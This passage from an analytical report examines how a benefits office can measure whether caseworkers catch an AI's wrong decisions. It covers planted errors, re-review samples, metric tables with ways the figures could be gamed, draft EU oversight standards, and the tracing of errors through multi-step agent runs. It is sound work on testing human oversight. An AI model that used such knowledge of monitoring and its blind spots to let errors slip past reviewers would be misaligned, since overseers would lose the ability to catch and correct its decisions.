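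Caseworkers caught 38% of the planted errors, but re-review gave an estimate of about 30% for their catch rate. The gap could be due to chance, because the re-review found only 12 missed errors. Even if both methods were measuring the same true rate, their estimates would differ by eight points or more about one time in five.

The planted errors were probably also easier to catch, because too many of them were wrong income figures. Reweighting them by type lowers the result to 27%, which more than closes the gap.

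The office should report the re-review figure as its catch rate, because it comes from the AI's real errors. Planted errors are better for tracking change. Even if they are a little too easy, a fall from 38% to 25% on the same mix of errors would mean something had gone wrong.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Data needed | How often | Who runs it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
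| Catch rate | Errors caught ÷ (caught + estimated missed) | Random sample of approved cases, with full files | Yearly | Examiner appointed by the ministry | Pick a lenient examiner, or relabel errors as "disputed" |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Planted errors flagged ÷ planted errors | Known errors in realistic proportions | All year, reported every six months | Quality team that doesn't manage the caseworkers | Plant easy errors, or tip off staff |
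| False-alarm rate | Sound proposals flagged ÷ all sound proposals | Second look at every flagged case | Monthly | Team that re-examines flagged cases | Count doubtful flags as justified |
| Visible share | Errors an expert can find from the screen ÷ all errors tested | About 100 known errors, caught and missed | When the screen or the AI changes | Experts from another office | Test only errors that caseworkers caught |
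| Loss on the AI's errors | Catch rate with the AI's answer hidden − catch rate with it shown | The same errors, judged both ways | When the screen or the AI changes | Quality team | Leave the AI's summary visible in the "hidden" version |
| Correction share | Errors corrected before harm ÷ errors caught | Dates of flag, correction and payment | Monthly | Office, with spot checks by the ministry | Don't log flags that nobody acts on |
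| Recurrence | Rate of the same error after a repair, compared with before | Random sample of new cases where it could occur | Three months after each repair | Examiner | Define the error so narrowly that variants don't count |
| Time to stop | Time from the first warning until the AI stops | Unannounced drill | Yearly | Evaluator from outside the office | Warn the manager beforehand |

The office can run most of these measurements itself, as long as an outsider draws the samples and repeats a randomly chosen part of the work, as the engineers did with the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

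Langer and colleagues summarise a seminar whose participants proposed other measures, such as reviewers' knowledge of the AI, motivation and mental workload, and the cost of oversight. These can help explain a low catch rate but can't replace the catch rate as a measure, because even knowledgeable and motivated caseworkers will miss an error that isn't on the screen.

### How many cases to check

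The required sample depends on whether the office wants to know its catch rate or detect a change in it.

For the catch rate, precision depends on how many missed errors the re-review finds, not on how many files the examiner reads. To estimate the number of missed errors to within a fraction *r* either way, the sample has to contain about (2/*r*)² of them. For a margin of 25%, that is 64. About 1.2% of approved decisions are wrong, so

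**files to re-review ≈ 64 / 0.012 ≈ 5,300**

At 15 minutes a file, this would take one examiner about eight months. A margin of 50% requires finding only 16 missed errors, which would take about 1,300 files. A sensible compromise is to re-review 1,000 files a year and combine the results over several years, unless the AI or the review process changes so much that the older results no longer apply.

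Detecting a change takes fewer cases, because the tester already knows where the planted errors are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of Δ between two periods, the office needs about

**planted errors in each period ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / Δ²**

where *p* is the average of the two catch rates. To detect a rise from 38% to 48%, it needs 16 × 0.43 × 0.57 / 0.01, or about 390 in each period. The 400 planted errors a year are therefore just enough to detect a ten-point change from one year to the next. A five-point change would need about 1,500 a year. If the office compares half-years, with 200 planted errors in each, it can reliably detect only changes of about 14 points.

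### Reporting by type, severity and group

Twelve missed errors are too few to divide into categories, so the office has to decide in advance which categories to measure separately. Suppose it approves 5,000 decisions a year to stop a payment altogether, the most harmful kind to get wrong. An ordinary sample of 1,000 files would contain about 50 of these decisions, probably with no errors among them.

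The examiner could instead read 1,000 of the 5,000. If she finds 15 wrong, there are about 75 missed errors of this kind in total. If caseworkers caught another 25 during the year, their catch rate for wrongly stopped payments is 25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 37%. The annual report should list this rate separately, whatever the overall rate is.

Comparing groups of claimants by catch rate alone can be misleading. Suppose a tenth of claimants send in foreign-language documents, and the AI misreads these more often.

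| | AI errors per 1,000 proposals | Catch rate | Errors missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the local language | 14 | 28% | 10 |
| Documents in a foreign language | 40 | 40% | 24 |

Caseworkers catch a larger share of the errors in the second group, perhaps because they know to look more closely. But people in that group are still more than twice as likely to receive a wrong decision. The report should therefore give the number of missed errors per 1,000 decisions next to each catch rate.

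### When to measure again

In their paper on testing compliance, Langer and colleagues leave open whether to repeat tests after system updates or staff changes. The four steps suggest repeating the measurements that a change could affect.

A new AI model can affect nearly all of them, because it will probably make different mistakes. The screen may not show the evidence needed to catch the new errors, and the planted errors will no longer resemble the real ones. Before switching, the office should run the new model on old cases with known answers, note what it gets wrong, and plant some of those errors.

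New staff mainly affect *d*, the share of visible errors that caseworkers notice, and so does a rise in the number of cases per person. Planted errors will eventually show either effect, but slowly. If a quarter of the caseworkers are new, or the workload has risen by a fifth, the office could plant a year's worth of errors in three months. (Those thresholds are a matter of judgment.)

The catch rate can fall even when caseworkers miss fewer errors. If a new model makes half as many errors, caseworkers may notice a smaller share of them because errors are rarer. The catch rate might drop from 30% to 25%, but missed errors would still fall from about 1,180 to 630 a year.

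### Checklists or tests

A regulator can check whether an operator complies with an oversight requirement by using a checklist, which is much cheaper than an empirical test. Langer and colleagues give sample checklist items based on Article 14 of the AI Act, such as whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time, and researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

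Checklists are quick, but Langer and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete one. An inspector could ask about the overseers' skills, the maximum length of their shifts and any number of other details. Some items are also hard to verify. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss how hard it is to enforce the Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias. Even if an inspector could confirm that a caseworker was aware of this bias, the AI's answer might sway her just as much.

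Empirical tests produce direct evidence, but running them requires training in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one setting may not hold in another, and it may take several studies to answer a question such as which kind of explanation helps overseers most.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with empirical testing, for instance by adding a test when the checklist doesn't give a clear result. Testing only in those cases would miss the most worrying operators, those who tick every box but still catch very few errors, because their checklist results would look clear.

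It would be better for the inspector to use the checklist to find failures and the test to confirm success. The inspector doesn't need an experiment to know that oversight is inadequate if there is no working stop button or caseworkers have no authority to override the AI. An operator that passes the checklist would then have to show a measured catch rate, at least where errors can do serious harm. Operators that fail the checklist would know what to fix and wouldn't have to pay for a test.

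Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an operator can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available. To prevent this, the office should write down before each test what it will measure and what it will do if the result is poor.

### The state of the standards

Technical standards could specify what operators must demonstrate, but no public information about the two standards on human oversight indicates that either will require measuring the share of errors that human overseers catch.

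The European draft is Part 3 of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. DIN, the German standards institute, released it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The published contents list includes clauses on how quickly people must be able to react, on overload, and on overriding or reversing outputs. For remote biometric identification, it also includes clauses on reviewers' competence and independence.

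The draft comes closest to a catch rate in clause 5.5.2, "Testing for automation bias", but the title doesn't specify what the test must measure or what result would pass. According to the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from BSI, Britain's standards body, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. In most cases that means the vendor rather than the benefits office.

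The international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is meant for all kinds of organisations. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes the draft as guidance, so it is unlikely to set a minimum catch rate. Member countries began voting on the draft in November 2025. Both standards were still under development in July 2026, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

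Work on the European standards is late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including setting up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the EU's Official Journal had listed the standard on quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

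The wording of a clause like 5.5.2 could decide in practice whether "effective" oversight means attending a course or passing a test, which is a good reason to let outsiders see how the drafters reach their decisions. The European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about that process in its notice of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

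A standard should start by requiring operators to measure their catch rate by a fixed method and publish it, rather than by setting a minimum. The legal working group at the seminar concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment, so no experiment can supply the number. Operators could also meet a minimum easily by planting obvious errors. And the standard would have to specify the sample size. The benefits office, for example, would have to catch at least 217 out of 400 planted errors, or 54%, to show with 95% confidence that it catches more than half of all such errors. Regulators could set minimums for particular uses later, once they know what rates are achievable.

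### What to do when the catch rate is low

The first option is to send people fewer cases and choose them better. Suppose the office picks out the 20,000 proposals most likely to be wrong and gives caseworkers five times as long for each, with the full record. If those proposals contain 70% of the errors and caseworkers notice 70% of what they can see, then

**prevention rate = 0.7 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 39%**

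This is a big improvement on 24%, with the same staff. Errors would also make up about 6% of the cases caseworkers see instead of 1.7%, which should help people notice them. But if the selected proposals contained only 40% of the errors, the prevention rate would be 22%, slightly worse than now.

Reviewers can catch an error only if the case is selected for review. The EDPS recommends that a welfare system should alert a person when, for example, income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. It also cautions that an automated system may detect its own uncertainty and still not hand over the case. An AI that misreads a payslip may also assign high confidence to the wrong figure. The office should therefore re-review a random sample of the 80,000 proposals that nobody sees. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR would also require the office to have a legal basis for deciding those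 cases automatically.

The office could also run an automated first check on every proposal. In Anthropic's experiment, such a check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. The office should test its check with the same planted errors and re-review that it uses for caseworkers, and then test the two together. Suppose the check catches 60% of errors and caseworkers catch 30%. Together they would catch 72% if their misses were unrelated, but only 66% if caseworkers catch just 15% of the errors that get past the check. Caseworkers might also read less carefully once they know that proposals have already been checked. False alarms matter too, because a check that flags 5% of sound proposals would create nearly 5,000 extra cases a year.

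The obvious remedy is to give caseworkers more time or information, which would help more with some cases than others. The EDPS points out that a person needs less time to confirm that a photo shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. Similarly, a caseworker can compare a payslip with a figure faster than they can judge hardship. The office could try a lighter workload with a random half of its caseworkers before paying for it everywhere. With 200 planted errors in each half, the trial would reliably detect an improvement of about 14 points.

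If none of this works, the office should use the AI for less. It could let the AI propose new payments and increases, but leave decisions to stop a payment to caseworkers until the catch rate for those decisions is much higher than 25%. IBM's Watson for Oncology shows the risk of relying on human review that doesn't catch errors. The EDPS reports that it sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments, particularly for rare cancers and unusual patients on which it had not been adequately trained. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

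### Cost

Re-reviewing 1,000 files takes about 250 hours. If each planted error takes half an hour to prepare and follow up, 400 of them take 200 hours. Having experts judge 100 known errors, from the screen and from the full record, takes about 50 hours. In the first year, the office would need to re-review about 4,800 more files to find enough missed errors for the experts to judge, which adds 1,200 hours.

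The programme takes about 1,700 hours, or one full-time job, in the first year and less than a third of that afterwards. For an office with 20 caseworkers, it adds about 5% to the cost of review in the first year, which seems reasonable for finding out whether the review is worth paying for.

The objection is much stronger for a small operator. An employer that screens 300 applicants a year can't plant 400 errors among them. Langer and colleagues also warn that uncertainty about how to comply could hamper the use of AI in small businesses that can't afford a compliance department. The vendor could instead plant ten errors at each of 40 employers that use the same tool. The combined result would be as precise as the benefits office's, but ten errors are too few to measure any one employer's reviewers well, and the average would hide an employer whose reviewers approve everything.

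### Strain on staff and deception

Caseworkers may feel that planted errors are traps, and that managers will blame them for the AI's mistakes. This is a realistic fear. Gaube and colleagues note that organisations sometimes make individual overseers scapegoats for failures. The EDPS adds that people can exercise real control over a system only if they don't fear consequences from their employer for overriding it.

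The measurements can protect caseworkers. About 670 of the 1,176 errors they missed (57%) were impossible to find from their screens. Without that figure, a manager would probably have ordered more training. The office should agree with staff representatives to report results for teams rather than individuals, and to fix the screen and the workload before looking at anyone's performance. If a caseworker does very badly over several years, a supervisor can offer help. The 400 planted cases add only 0.4% to the workload.

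Deception is a more serious objection, because an unannounced test works only if caseworkers believe that a false case is real. But the office can still tell every caseworker when they join that some cases will be tests, why it plants them, and who will see the results. Caseworkers are then deceived only about which cases are tests, and only until the tester tells them afterwards. A secret programme might give slightly more natural results, but staff would eventually find out and have good reason to distrust management.

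To protect claimants' interests, the tester should build planted cases from closed files with the names changed, so that no current claim is used as test material.

Stop drills may lead staff to dismiss a real emergency as another drill. The office should keep drills rare, tell staff to treat every warning as real, and reveal a drill only after staff have acted. Someone who knows about the drill should watch it throughout and be able to call it off.

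### Agents that take many linked actions

So far, each proposal has been a separate decision. Suppose the office replaces its AI with an agent that reads a claimant's letters, updates the household record, recalculates the benefit, notifies the housing authority and writes to the claimant. If the agent records the wrong number of children at the start, every later step can follow correctly from that number. A caseworker who checks only the final letter against the record will find that they match.

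Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and a further 67% of the run passed before it became visible in the result. In a 50-step run, an error made around step 9 would not be visible in the result until about step 43.

In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, so a person reading the whole log could in principle have found it. But in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the faulty information. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the others, the fault often lay in a plan that the agent would have carried out again.

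These figures cover AI agents rather than human reviewers, and they include only failed runs, so they can't show how often agents correct themselves. The runs were also annotated by an AI model, Anthropic's Claude. Wang and colleagues could compare Claude's findings with human labels of the decisive mistake for 88 runs. In 37 of those, Claude traced the error to an earlier step than the one humans had labelled.

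The office would have to change its measurements. It should count errors by origin, so that one wrong household record counts once and not again in each step that relies on it. It should plant errors early in a run and record how many steps pass before someone notices them. And it should count a catch as successful only if it comes before the first action that the office can't undo.

Suppose caseworkers flag 40 of 100 planted errors on a test copy of the system, but flag 25 of the 40 only after the agent has notified the housing authority. The catch rate is 40%, but caseworkers stopped only 15% of the errors before the notice went out. For the other 25, the evaluator should check whether the office can find and reverse every consequence, including the notice to the housing authority. Re-review also takes longer. If reading a full run takes an hour instead of 15 minutes, one examiner needs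 about six months to re-review 1,000 runs.

Gaube and colleagues think that real-time human oversight may not be feasible where several agents act together quickly, and that such systems may need limits set before they go into use. The draft European standard has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The office can test limits much as it tests people. If the agent isn't allowed to stop a payment without a caseworker's approval, an evaluator can plant a case on the test copy that strongly favours stopping the payment, and check whether the payment stops.
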